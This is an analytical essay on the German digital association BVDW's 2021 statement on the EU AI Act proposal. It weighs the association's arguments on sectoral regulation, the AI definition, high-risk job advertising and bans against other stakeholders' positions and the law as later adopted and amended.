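# The BVDW's Response to the European Commission's 2021 AI Act Proposal

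## What did the BVDW submit, and what was it answering?

The Bundesverband Digitale Wirtschaft (BVDW, roughly "Federal Association for the Digital Economy") is a German trade association with many members in online advertising and publishing. On 6 August 2021 it issued a statement on the European Commission's proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act, the first attempt at a comprehensive AI law for the European Union. The BVDW agreed that Europe needed rules for AI and that they should be stricter where the risk was greater. It doubted that a single regulation for every sector was the right instrument, and it objected to the proposal's definition of AI, its list of high-risk uses and the paperwork it required. The proposal became law in 2024, after extensive changes, as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act.

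### The association

The BVDW's *Positionspapier zur Einführung einer Digitalabgabe* (2026), a paper on a proposed levy on digital platforms, describes the association as representing companies that run digital business models or create value with digital technology. That could include most of the economy, so the association's activities give a better idea of where it stands. It organizes DMEXCO, a trade fair for digital marketing, and belongs to IAB Europe, the European association for online advertising, and the ZAW, the umbrella body of the German advertising industry.

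The BVDW's *Stellungnahme zur nationalen Durchführung der KI-Verordnung (KI-VO)* (2025), dated 10 October 2025, puts its membership at over 600 companies, including large and small digital firms, agencies and publishers. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), from the federal parliament's lobby register, lists 813 members as of 29 June 2026, made up of 562 organisations and 251 individuals. The two figures do not quite match, and neither describes 2021, since the BVDW's statement from that year gives no number. Its lobbying operation is small, with reported spending of between 370,001 and 380,000 euros in 2025 and staff time equal to 4.2 full-time posts.

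Advertisers, agencies and publishers had already been using AI for years when the Commission proposed the AI Act. In a survey that the BVDW (2018) cited, 78 percent of the experts questioned called AI important or fairly important to their business models, and digital companies expected it to add 22 percent to their revenue on average. These hopes explain the industry's interest in the law. AI sorts web pages and apps by subject so that advertisements appear in suitable places, and the BVDW feared that the draft would oblige companies to disclose its use. Publishers that sell space for job advertisements had a further reason for interest because the draft listed recruitment as a high-risk use.

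### What the Commission had proposed

The Commission's draft of 21 April 2021 followed a European AI strategy in 2018, ethics guidelines from an expert group, a White Paper in February 2020 and a public consultation. The Commission chose a regulation, which applies directly in every member state without national legislation. It also chose a horizontal approach, meaning one set of rules for a technology in every sector. The BVDW preferred sectoral regulation, which adds separate rules to the existing law of each field, such as health or energy.

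In the explanatory memorandum to its draft regulation, *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2021), the European Commission described its approach as proportionate and limited to minimum requirements. It named four aims: to ensure that AI systems on the European market are safe and respect fundamental rights, to give companies the legal certainty they need to invest, to enable authorities to enforce the law effectively, and to prevent the single market from breaking up into national regimes. The BVDW also wanted legal certainty, and its main criticism was that the draft would not provide it.

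The draft sets stricter obligations for riskier uses of AI. Article 5 bans the riskiest practices, including the scoring of citizens' social behaviour by public authorities and, with exceptions, police use of live facial recognition and similar remote identification in public places.

High-risk systems are the tier below the banned practices. Companies may sell them only if they meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a machine or a medical device, that already needs an outside check under European product law. It is also high-risk if it serves one of the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring and the running of critical infrastructure. The proposal lets the Commission add to that list later.

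Most of the duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, a check by the provider or an outside body that the system meets the requirements. If the system is part of a machine, a medical device or a toy, this check is part of the existing procedure for that product, so even the 2021 draft relies partly on sector-specific procedures.

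Article 52 adds transparency duties for a few uses, whether or not they are high-risk. Providers must design chatbots and other systems that interact with people so that those people are informed they are dealing with a machine. Users of systems that read emotions or categorise people by their biometric features must tell the people concerned. Deepfakes, meaning artificial or manipulated images, sound or video that appear real, must be labelled. The Commission called these duties minimal. The German consumer federation vzbv (2021) regretted that the draft required labels in only three areas and wanted consumers to receive individual explanations, while the BVDW feared that the article would cover too much.

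Everything else stays largely free of new duties, though existing law, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), still applies. The BVDW understood digital marketing to belong in this category in principle and agreed with that, but was concerned about where the category's boundaries lay.

The draft also contains measures to help innovation, especially at smaller companies. The best known is the regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a firm develops and tests a system for a limited time under an authority's supervision and guidance.

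### The statement of 6 August 2021

The BVDW's response (2021) is dated the day the Commission's consultation closed. The nine-page document is in German. Its two named contacts are Katharina Rieke, who headed the association's work on politics and society, and Anna Dietrich, its adviser for mobility, AI and smart cities. It opens with a short history of the draft, followed by a general assessment, a list of complaints, a list of demands and several pages of explanation.

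The BVDW supported the Commission's main aim of promoting safe and lawful AI that respects fundamental rights. It endorsed the risk-based method and said it understood the idea of banning some applications, but it wanted a more precise description of which ones. It generally preferred incentives to bans, and wanted no more regulation than necessary and a clear boundary with laws on data protection and IT security. It considered a comprehensive basic law premature while the science and the markets were still developing.

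Four things troubled the association most:

- a definition of AI that it considered far too broad
- legal uncertainty in general, and about high-risk systems in particular
- a large number of contradictions, especially in the transparency duties
- requirements and bureaucracy that were partly out of proportion, with high fines attached

The BVDW supported some of these complaints better than others. It discussed the definition and Annex III in some detail, with examples, but offered much less support for its claim that the draft contained contradictions. It never showed that a company could not obey two of the draft's provisions at once. Its complaint about Article 52 concerns scope rather than contradiction. The BVDW argued that the duty to inform people might extend to ordinary advertising technology, and that the Commission could not have intended this.

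The BVDW's four demands were clear terms and fields of application, regulation of effects instead of technology, less bureaucracy, and quick progress on the technical specifications. On the second, the BVDW argued that the danger comes from how and where someone uses an AI system, so the law should regulate the use and its consequences. The draft already did this to a degree, since Annex III lists uses. The BVDW wanted finer distinctions within those categories, and gave smart electricity meters as an example of something harmless that might fall under critical infrastructure.

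The fourth demand is the oddest part of the document because its heading asks for technical specifications, but the text below never mentions them. The BVDW had good reason to want specifications, which translate legal phrases into something engineers can test. Elsewhere it complained that Article 15 required an "appropriate level" of accuracy without defining it. The text under the fourth heading instead discusses sandboxes, which the BVDW thought unsuited to encouraging innovation, and the cost of documentation and certification early in a product's life. It ends by calling for clear rules that weigh effort against potential harm, and perhaps a new authority, provided it did not become excessively bureaucratic.

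The nine-page paper describes the German advertising industry's concerns about the proposal. It contains no cost estimate or survey of members, and it proposes no replacement wording for any article.

The BVDW wrote that it wanted to take part in the consultation with this text. A search of the Commission's feedback portal found no matching entry, so the only evidence for the submission is the document itself and the trade press.

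The press coverage was narrower than the statement. E-3 Magazine's *AI regulation harbors legal uncertainties* (2021), a machine-translated item in a magazine for users of SAP business software, quotes the BVDW's vice president, Achim Himmelreich. He called trustworthy and innovative AI a key factor for Europe as a place to do business, and said that people and the effects on them should be at the centre of all efforts. He criticised the horizontal approach, which he said brought "massive difficulties and legal uncertainties" because AI works in so many ways and fields. His remarks closely follow the statement's wording. The item doesn't mention the definition of AI, the high-risk list or advertising, and its one example comes from health care. It is dated 8 November 2021 but treats the consultation as current, so the date is probably a misreading of the German 11.08.2021, or 11 August.

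Rieke expressed much the same view in *AI regulation*, an interview for the BVDW's trade fair, DMEXCO. She welcomed the European approach and agreed that regulation was necessary, but considered the rules "in their current form" unhelpful to the goal.

### Positions before and after 2021

The BVDW had already commented on AI policy on 28 September 2018, when it answered a German government paper outlining a national AI strategy under twelve headings. It ranked the supply of usable data as the most important of the twelve, followed by an adapted legal framework with legal certainty, and then the transfer of research into business. It saw data protection law as the main obstacle. Machine learning improves with more data, while the GDPR requires companies to process as little personal data as they can, and 61 percent of the digital companies in a BVDW survey thought the existing rules did not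 suit AI. The association asked for the GDPR to be revised sector by sector, so its preference for sectoral rules predates the AI Act draft. It also warned that past reviews of the legal framework had tended to add bureaucracy.

On some other matters, the BVDW's position in 2018 was closer to the Commission's than its later statement suggests. It wanted companies to label chatbots, as Article 52 later required. It held that a human should always be able to make the final decision in especially risky services. It called for general standards of process and quality before anyone develops or deploys an AI system, whereas in 2021 it argued that documentation should come afterwards and depend on the use. It also suggested that companies might disclose where an algorithm's data came from, what commercial interest lay behind the system and how diverse the development team was. It opposed revealing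 how the algorithm worked and preferred a description of its function, with no duty to prove anything.

In 2018 the association also welcomed test fields and *Reallabore* ("real-world laboratories"), the word the German version of the draft uses for regulatory sandboxes, which the BVDW found inadequate three years later. The two positions are compatible, since it could support test laboratories but object to a particular scheme for them. The change may also be partly because the government was still collecting ideas in 2018, and none of them yet carried a fine.

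Before the draft, a BVDW expert group also drew up eight guidelines on AI. Marco Zingler, then a vice president of the association, explained the thinking behind them in E-3 Magazine's *Digital ethics*, an undated report that does not list the guidelines. He said the industry had asked what AI could do, and increasingly had to ask what it "should not be able to do". He thought the technology could break through only once the basic ethical questions were answered, and that transparency and education were the way to win trust.

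No BVDW paper on the draft has been found from 2022 and 2023, when the European Parliament and the member states were rewriting it, so the association's views during the negotiations are unclear. The earliest AI Act paper in its Deutscher Bundestag lobby register entry went to the economics ministry on 12 April 2024 and concerned the German authorities that would supervise the law. The entry contains no earlier papers on any subject, so it cannot be used to tell whether the BVDW wrote one about the draft. The BVDW has since written about the AI Act several times, most recently in its *Stellungnahme zum Vorschlag der Europäischen Kommission für eine digitale Omnibus-Verordnung über KI* (2026), dated 12 March 2026. That paper concerns the Digital Omnibus on AI, the Commission's proposal of November 2025 to amend the AI Act and delay parts of it.

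## Did the BVDW want one AI law for all sectors?

The BVDW supported European AI rules graded by risk, but it asked the Commission to add them to existing specialist laws instead of writing one law for all sectors. The European Union already regulates medical devices, machinery, vehicles and banks separately. AI clauses in each of those laws would still have been a European approach, and legislators could have graded the clauses by risk.

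The BVDW called a comprehensive law premature and doubted it was workable, yet presented sectoral changes as a way to deal with the risks of AI immediately. It did not explain why AI was too unsettled for a general law but ready for sectoral rules. Perhaps it thought mistakes in sectoral rules would do less damage, since a bad clause in the law on medical devices affects only medical devices.

### The case for separate rules

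The association's first reason was that risk depends on use. The same image-recognition method can sort holiday photographs or look for tumours, but only a mistake in the second use could kill a patient. But a single law can regulate uses too, and the draft's high-risk list largely did. The Bundesrat, the chamber of Germany's state governments, noted in its opinion of 17 September 2021 that the list was based on the field and purpose of use. It worried that the draft's very broad definition of AI would make almost any small search or sorting algorithm high-risk once someone intended it for a listed purpose. The BVDW's criticism that the Commission was regulating a technology therefore applies mainly to the definition.

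The BVDW only touched on a better version of the argument. The draft selects high-risk systems by use but applies the same requirements to all of them, from recruitment software to medical devices. Requirements that have to suit so many products are bound to be general, like the "appropriate level" of accuracy that the BVDW complained about. A law on medical imaging could specify a figure or a test. The Commission planned to leave such details to harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that companies can follow to be presumed compliant.

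The BVDW also argued that sectoral rules would fit each field more closely and carry no danger of over-regulation. The second claim goes too far, since legislators responsible for a single sector can also write too many rules. A company that sells one product to hospitals, banks and employers might also have to follow three sets of rules. The BVDW had such companies in mind when it wrote, elsewhere in the same passage, that the value of scalable digital products lies in using data across industries. A single law has obvious advantages for these companies, and the association did not say how it would weigh them against the closer fit of sectoral rules.

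The BVDW's most specific reason for preferring sectoral rules concerned health care. It believed that such rules could settle many open legal questions about AI and patient data by taking precedence over the GDPR's general provisions and spelling out what those provisions meant in a hospital or laboratory. This would have been an advantage over the draft AI Act, which left the GDPR as it was. But the BVDW named none of the open questions, so it is hard to judge how many a health law could have answered, or whether patients would have kept the same protection.

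The association also wanted to avoid overlap with other laws. It argued that if the AI Act was to be a product law, the Commission should keep data protection out of it entirely and draw a similar line with cybersecurity law. The Commission had already stated in its explanatory memorandum that the draft did not affect the GDPR and only supplemented it, but companies would still have to obey both. A clean separation would have been difficult because the draft required providers to examine training data so that their systems did not discriminate, a product quality requirement that often involves personal data. The draft already partly addressed the BVDW's concern about cybersecurity. Under Article 42, a system certified under the EU's existing cybersecurity scheme would count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covered them.

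The BVDW also feared that the restrictions in the planned ePrivacy Regulation, which extended to non-personal data, would stifle much of the innovation AI could bring. The regulation was a separate proposal on the confidentiality of electronic communications that would also have governed cookies. This issue mattered a great deal to online advertisers but had little to do with whether to have one AI law or several, since the ePrivacy rules would have applied either way. The rules never took effect, because the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

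### Smart meters and the problem of gradation

The BVDW used smart meters as an example of the problem with a single AI law for all sectors. It wrote that the draft classed all AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk. That would include meters that record a household's energy use and help individual customers or groups of customers balance their consumption.

The draft is narrower than this, because point 2 of Annex III covers only AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Article 3 defines a safety component as a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. A program that reads a meter and suggests running the washing machine at night meets neither condition, so it would not have been high-risk under point 2.

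A harder case is software that uses data from thousands of meters to switch heat pumps and car chargers on and off to keep the grid stable. If it fails, homes could lose power. The BVDW's reference to a "collective" energy balance might include such software, but then the example is no longer obviously harmless. The objection still applies to products between these two cases, whose providers would have to judge whether they counted as safety components. The AI Act as adopted keeps the limit to safety components and adds critical digital infrastructure to the list. Its recitals offer some guidance, giving systems that monitor water pressure as an example of a safety component.

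The German Bar Association also found the draft's categories too coarse, though for different reasons. *DAV Position Paper on Commission’s Artificial Intelligence Act Proposal* (Pingen, 2022) summarises the association's position paper of 25 November 2021, which welcomed regulation by risk but objected that a system was either high-risk or not, with little room for levels in between. This objection is slightly unfair, since the draft also included bans and a few transparency duties, but the expensive obligations did apply either all together or not at all.

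The lawyers would have fixed the draft differently from the BVDW. Their criticism does not support sectoral regulation, because a single law for all sectors can have five levels of risk as easily as two. They did not want a lighter law either. They regretted that the draft did not ban predictive policing or AI systems that make judicial decisions on their own, and they thought its definition of AI was too narrow, while the BVDW thought it was far too broad.

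### Why the Commission chose a horizontal law

The Commission had considered the sectoral route before the BVDW proposed it. Its impact assessment compared these options:

- an EU scheme for voluntary labelling
- ad hoc rules for individual sectors
- a horizontal law based on risk and proportionality
- the same horizontal law, with voluntary codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk
- a horizontal law with mandatory requirements for every AI system, whatever its risk

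The Commission chose a single law for all sectors, combined with codes of conduct, which it called option 3+. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which vets the Commission's impact assessments, gave the first version of the assessment a negative opinion after a meeting in December 2020. It approved a thoroughly revised version in March 2021, a month before the Commission published the draft law.

The Commission expected its preferred option to protect safety and fundamental rights at a low cost, because only high-risk systems would have to meet the requirements. It also expected people to trust AI more and buy more of it, and companies to have the legal certainty to supply it. Some member states were already considering their own AI laws, but the Commission expected that they would no longer have a reason to pass them, which would keep the single market from being divided.

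These are respectable reasons, but few of them count against the BVDW's proposal. The low cost is an advantage over a law that burdens every AI system. The danger of a divided market is a reason to prefer European law to national law, and the BVDW also wanted European law. The memorandum contains no direct rebuttal of the sectoral option. It records that most participants in the 2020 consultation supported regulation by risk and wanted those risks assessed according to the sector and the individual case. Several also warned against overlapping and contradictory obligations, a concern the BVDW shared.

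The Commission's best argument, made in its discussion of proportionality, was that the requirements dealt with risks that other existing laws did not cover. Extending sector law works well for products it already covers, such as pacemakers and lifts, but no comparable product law covers software that ranks job applicants. For recruitment and several other uses in Annex III, the BVDW's approach would have meant writing new laws or leaving a gap, and the association did not say which it preferred.

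The draft was a compromise between the two approaches. It used existing product checks for machines and medical devices, left AI in banks to the financial supervisors, and built some of its procedures into banking law. It did not apply directly to cars and aircraft. Instead, the EU would have to take the AI requirements into account when it next wrote detailed rules under the laws on vehicles and aviation. The Bundesrat welcomed the use of sectoral expertise for machines, but complained that the treatment of cars left an important field of AI unregulated. The main risk of the sectoral route is that nothing new applies until lawmakers amend the sector's own law.

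In one industry, machinery, the EU has since ended up close to what the BVDW recommended in 2021. The AI Act was still a horizontal law when the EU adopted it in 2024, but in 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI took machinery out of the part that applies directly. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the EU's Machinery Regulation. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue from a trade union perspective that this leaves workers in limbo for two years, and give the example of a forklift truck whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a person.

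### One law, many supervisors

By 2025 the BVDW had stopped arguing about whether there should be a single law and turned to which authorities would enforce the AI Act, a decision the Act left to each member state. Its October 2025 paper responded to a German draft law on enforcement. After the federal cabinet approved a revised version, the BVDW commented again in its *Position zur nationalen Durchführung der KI-Verordnung (KI-VO)* (2026), dated 9 April. Both papers treat the AI Act as the central framework for AI, and the BVDW listed uniform interpretation of the Act among the strengths of the 2025 draft.

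The BVDW's later position does not contradict its earlier one, because sectoral rules and sectoral supervision are different things. Sectoral rules would impose different duties on a bank and a hospital, whereas under sectoral supervision the two answer to different authorities, which may all enforce the same duties. In 2021 the BVDW asked for sectoral rules. In 2025 and 2026 it accepted a common set of rules and welcomed the use of existing supervisors for products and finance, but worried that these authorities would interpret the rules differently. By then there was little point in repeating the 2021 demand, because a German law could not have changed the content of a European regulation. Neither of the later papers revisits whether the horizontal approach was right.

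The BVDW sought legal certainty in both 2021 and 2026, but its emphasis changed. In 2021 it saw the variety of AI as a reason for different rules. In April 2026 it argued that AI's constant development made uniform application essential, because conflicting interpretations would slow innovation and raise compliance costs.

The BVDW saw the division of supervision among federal, state and sectoral authorities as the main danger. Two authorities might classify the same system differently, or one might test it more thoroughly than the other. They would also compete for the same few AI experts, and the BVDW doubted that the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for networks such as telecoms and energy, could fill the 129 posts planned for 2027. It also wondered whether data protection authorities could extend their expertise to product regulation.

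The BVDW proposed strengthening the KoKIVO, a coordination and competence centre that the government planned to set up at the Bundesnetzagentur. The centre would decide questions that arise in every sector, such as how to classify a system, which criteria to test it against, and where the AI Act overlaps with data protection or financial supervision. All the responsible authorities could take part in a formal procedure, and every authority would have to apply the published decisions, even if it had not taken part. Each authority would still handle the cases in its own field, and there would be safeguards for the media, which German law protects from state control.

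In October 2025 the BVDW also wanted to give the Bundesnetzagentur the power to set guidelines for the other authorities. The April paper drops this and relies on joint decisions, which state governments would probably find easier to accept. The BVDW said its model preserved the powers of the states and the sectoral authorities. That is only partly true, because an authority loses some of its independence when it has to apply an interpretation it disagrees with.

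The Bundestag passed the law on 11 June 2026 without binding decisions. The Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) records that the states decided on 10 July not to call for mediation, and the law took effect on 29 July. The final text, in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), makes the Bundesnetzagentur responsible wherever the law names no other authority. Existing product regulators supervise AI in their products, the financial regulator BaFin supervises AI in financial services, and state authorities supervise its use by state bodies. The KoKIVO advises them on request and is to "work towards" uniform answers to cross-sector questions.

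Parliament slightly strengthened the centre. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the committee report on the bill, the centre may now offer training and recommendations for testing on its own initiative. A new committee of federal and state authorities will discuss actual cases, but neither its discussions nor the centre's recommendations are binding.

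The German internet industry association eco (2026) shared the BVDW's concern. It objected that the centre still could not issue instructions and warned of a "federal patchwork". *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026), an overview by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, compares the law with the GDPR, under which a European board can settle disagreements between data protection authorities. The German law has no equivalent. The BVDW's proposal looks fairly modest, since data protection authorities already work under such a system.

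The BVDW had asked for the state media authorities to supervise AI in their field, and it got roughly what it wanted. The law makes the states responsible for AI that media providers use for journalism or advertising, though each state decides which authority supervises it. For the BVDW's own industry, this creates the kind of division the association had warned about. If a publisher and a retailer use the same AI tool to place advertisements, the publisher answers to a state authority and the retailer, as a rule, to the Bundesnetzagentur. The federal government must review how well the authorities work together by the end of January 2028, and a second review, due by July 2029, must consider companies' views of the arrangement.

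## Which systems did the BVDW think the draft wrongly covered?

The BVDW questioned the idea of a single law. It also thought that the definition of AI, the high-risk list, the bans and the transparency duties covered too much or had unclear limits.

### The definition of AI

Article 3 of the draft defined an AI system as software that pursues human-defined objectives and generates outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, that influence its surroundings. Its developers also had to have used at least one technique from Annex I, which listed three groups:

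- machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data
- approaches based on logic and knowledge, such as expert systems, which apply specialists' rules to new cases
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (a way of updating probabilities as evidence comes in), and methods of search and optimisation

The BVDW concluded that nearly every software application would qualify as AI, including anything that used statistics. This is somewhat exaggerated, since a program that stores addresses uses none of the techniques listed in Annex I. But a route planner does, because finding the shortest route is an optimisation problem, and few people would have thought of it as AI. The BVDW would have had a stronger case if its summary of Annex I had included search and optimisation.

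The BVDW wanted the law to cover AI in a narrower sense because it believed that the typical dangers came mainly from self-learning systems. It also asked for a definition based on positive features and warned against a broad one with exceptions. The draft already defined AI by positive features, without exceptions, but too much ordinary software had those features.

Being covered, however, brought few duties by itself. Suppose an ice-cream wholesaler uses a program that fits a straight line to last summer's sales and temperatures. The line predicts 200 tubs at 0°C and 30 more for each degree above that, so 950 tubs on a 25-degree day. This is linear regression, a statistical approach, so the program would have been an AI system under the draft. But Annex III did not list sales forecasts, Article 5 did not ban them, and the program does not interact with customers or generate fake pictures.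 The draft only encouraged the program's provider to follow a voluntary code of conduct.

If an employer used the same method to score job applicants by their exam marks and years of experience, the draft would have classed the system as high-risk. The BVDW might have replied that such a simple formula is easy to check and does not need the same rules as a neural network. That is a reasonable argument for lighter requirements, but an applicant unfairly rejected by the formula is no better off than one unfairly rejected by a neural network. The BVDW also demanded that the law regulate effects instead of technology. A broad definition with a limited list of uses fits that demand better than a law that covers only self-learning systems.

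The consumer federation vzbv made much the same argument. *Artificial intelligence needs real world regulation* (2021), dated one day before the BVDW's statement, calls the draft's definition "appropriate, and not too broad". vzbv cared about whether software prepares or makes decisions about consumers, whatever technique it uses. It also expected a law restricted to machine learning to become outdated as soon as new methods emerged.

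Seven national AI associations, including Germany's KI Bundesverband, took a position between the two in the European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission's regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They agreed with the BVDW that almost any software could count as AI under the draft, and wanted the definition to cover only "real AI applications". But they also wanted the bans and obligations to apply to other techniques with an equivalent effect, so that companies couldn't avoid the law by using a method outside the definition. Their proposal would have excluded the ice-cream forecast but probably still covered the formula for scoring applicants. The BVDW did not discuss this kind of avoidance, the main weakness of a narrow definition.

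The AI Act no longer has a list of techniques. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's version of the Act with the latest changes marked, gives the current definition. An AI system is a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and infers from its input how to generate outputs. The recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, but still include some logic- and knowledge-based approaches.

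The new definition comes fairly close to what the BVDW wanted if by "self-learning" it meant software that derives its behaviour from data during development. If it meant software that keeps changing after it is sold, the law is much broader than the BVDW wished, because the word "may" makes that kind of adaptation optional.

Bankenverband's *Die Forderungen der deutschen Wirtschaft zur Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung* (2024), a paper of demands from German business, calls the adopted definition clearly narrower than the draft's but still open to interpretation. It urges the Commission to exclude linear models and established statistical methods such as logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome.

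The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition exclude basic data processing and simple predictions, such as estimating a shop's daily sales from its past average, so the ice-cream forecast probably no longer counts as AI. The guidelines also mention linear and logistic regression, but in an awkward passage about systems that improve or speed up established optimisation methods. In its *Positionspapier des Gesamtverbandes der Deutschen Versicherungswirtschaft zur Definition eines KI-Systems*, dated 16 December 2025, the German insurers' association (GDV) reads this passage as a clear exclusion. But it also reports that some national authorities had difficulty interpreting the definition, and it asks the Commission to confirm the exclusion.

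Whether logistic regression counts as AI matters a lot in credit scoring, which Annex III lists as high-risk and for which lenders have long used the method. If it is not AI, a lender that uses it does not have to follow the high-risk rules, even though the effect on a rejected borrower is the same. The question remains open because the guidelines do not bind the courts. Companies now have a general definition with a set of exceptions, which is roughly what the BVDW warned against in 2021.

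The definition has also become more important in one respect, because Article 4 of the AI Act requires providers and professional users of any AI system to help their staff understand AI. The draft had no such duty. In March 2026 the BVDW supported a Commission proposal to move this duty to the Commission and the member states. The final amendment keeps it with companies but does not require them to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

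### Job advertising and the high-risk list

The BVDW's concern about job advertising was better founded. It wrote that the employment category in Annex III covered a wide range of systems, "possibly" including advertising campaigns, and that this would have considerable consequences for German advertisers and publishers active in recruitment. The draft explicitly mentioned job advertising. Wolters Kluwer's *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI*, a commentary on labour law, quotes point 4 of the annex, which covered systems for recruiting or selecting people, "notably for advertising vacancies", and for filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The commentary considered the high-risk label appropriate for AI at work but the protection for workers far from sufficient.

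There is good reason to treat some job advertising as risky. If men click on an engineering vacancy more often and software therefore shows it mostly to men, many qualified women will never hear of the job. They cannot complain about a rejection because they never applied. vzbv pointed to a similar problem in housing, where the US housing department charged Facebook with discrimination in 2019 over its targeted advertising.

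The draft's wording covered more than this problem required. "Advertising vacancies" could include a tool that posts one advertisement on twenty job boards without choosing who sees it. But the BVDW probably overestimated the effect on publishers. Most duties fell on the provider, and a publisher that bought its advertising software would usually have been only a user. A system also had to be intended for recruitment, which arguably excluded a general advertising server that delivered some job advertisements, though the draft could have made this clearer.

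The AI Act now refers to systems intended "to place targeted job advertisements". The BVDW had asked for clarification and narrower wording, and the word "targeted" provides some of both. It also confirms that targeted job advertising, the kind most valuable to the industry, is high-risk. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the 2026 amendments postponed the duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, including employment, to 2 December 2027.

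Article 6(3), another addition to the draft, exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must fulfil at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- it detects patterns or deviations in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, unless a person properly reviews it
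- it does preparatory work for an assessment

Software that converts CVs into a uniform format could qualify for the exemption. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which under the GDPR means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as their interests or behaviour. An advertising system that selects people for a vacancy by their browsing history profiles them, so it remains high-risk. A system that places a nursing vacancy beside an article about hospitals is more likely to be exempt, because it may not profile anyone. It is also unclear whether such an advertisement is "targeted" at all.

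The exemption partly provides the finer distinctions the BVDW wanted, and the Bankenverband welcomed it in its paper. A provider that relies on it must still document its reasoning and register the system. The Act also required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. On 12 March the BVDW still complained that the scope of the high-risk rules was not clear enough.

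### How the list can change

The BVDW supported Article 7(2) of the draft, which it wrongly described as a narrow definition of high-risk systems. The article listed criteria that the Commission had to consider before adding a use to Annex III, including how many people the use might harm, whether they could avoid it and whether the harm was reversible. A company could not use the criteria to argue that its recruitment software was harmless.

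The association also asked how Article 7(2) would apply to the uses already on the list. It would not apply to them, because the draft let the Commission add uses but not remove them. The BVDW came close to identifying this gap. The draft partly answered its question about how the Commission would update the list. Article 84 required a review every year, and either the European Parliament or the Council could block an addition.

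vzbv found the same article too restrictive from the other side. The Commission could add uses only within the eight areas already in Annex III, and only because of risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The federation wanted to remove the limit to existing areas and make economic harm a sufficient reason. It also wanted the list itself to include insurance, debt collection, automated investment and access to housing. Its example of economic harm was a payment provider that apparently rejected customers' transfers automatically because the stated purpose did not match its specifications, and then sent in a debt collector.

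Under the AI Act, the Commission can also change or remove uses, as long as removing one does not lower the overall level of protection. This fills the gap that prompted the BVDW's question. The limit to the eight areas remains, but lawmakers added life and health insurance pricing to the list, so vzbv also got part of what it wanted.

### How many systems were hard to classify?

The BVDW gave no figures to support its claim that companies would not know whether their systems were high-risk. Some evidence came later from *Empfehlungen für innovationsfreundliche Klassifizierungsregeln in der KI-Verordnung* (2023), a study by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in business. With partner companies, appliedAI turned the Commission's draft and amendments from April 2022 into a series of questions. It then applied them to 106 AI systems from a public library of business examples.

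It classified 18 percent of the systems as high-risk and 42 percent as low-risk, and could not decide about 40 percent. One system was possibly illegal. Depending on how the unclear cases turned out, the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18 to 58 percent, whereas the Commission had estimated 5 to 15 percent. The results varied greatly between departments:

| Business function | Systems | High-risk | Unclear | Low-risk |
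|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Accounting and finance | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Customer service | 14 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Marketing and sales | 14 | 0 | 1 | 13 |

The appliedAI study supports the BVDW's general complaint about legal uncertainty, but not its concern for its own industry. Marketing had the clearest results of any department, and nearly all of its systems were low-risk. In employment, the doubts were about phrases in point 4 other than the one on advertising. For example, appliedAI could not tell when software "allocates" a task to a worker and when it recommends one.

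The percentages are weak evidence about the market as a whole, because the library was not a random sample and the study left out most AI in products and specialised industrial processes. Some cases may also have been unclear because the descriptions were short, which would be less of a problem for a provider that knows its own system. The study tested an early text, so it cannot show how many systems would be hard to classify under the final AI Act, which has a new definition of AI and an exemption in Article 6(3).

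### The bans

The BVDW said least about the bans. It mentioned only the ban on remote biometric identification in public places, and asked for a more precise description of it without identifying an unclear phrase.

The possibly illegal system in the appliedAI study shows that the request was reasonable. Security staff at Oakland airport in California used software to search for weapons and to recognise staff and regular visitors from live images of their faces. The draft banned live remote identification only for law enforcement, with exceptions for certain threats and searches for suspects. It is debatable whether airport security is law enforcement, and appliedAI had too little information to decide whether an exception applied.

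Others wanted the bans to be wider as well as clearer. The European AI Forum, a group of AI associations, asked the Commission to also ban identification from recorded images and to drop the exceptions for particular crimes. vzbv wanted to extend the ban to private companies.

The BVDW did not comment on the draft's ban most closely related to advertising, which prohibited subliminal techniques used to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause physical or psychological harm. The consumer federation vzbv thought this ban would be almost unenforceable, because nobody could prove that a provider had intended the distortion. It proposed a general ban on AI that exploits "dark patterns", meaning designs that manipulate users' choices, for example by making a subscription hard to cancel.

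The final AI Act is closer to vzbv's position than the draft was. It covers deceptive techniques as well as subliminal ones, applies to effects as well as intentions, and requires "significant harm" of any kind. This could have affected advertisers more seriously than anything the BVDW complained about, but under the recitals, ordinary advertising that complies with the law is not in itself harmful manipulation.

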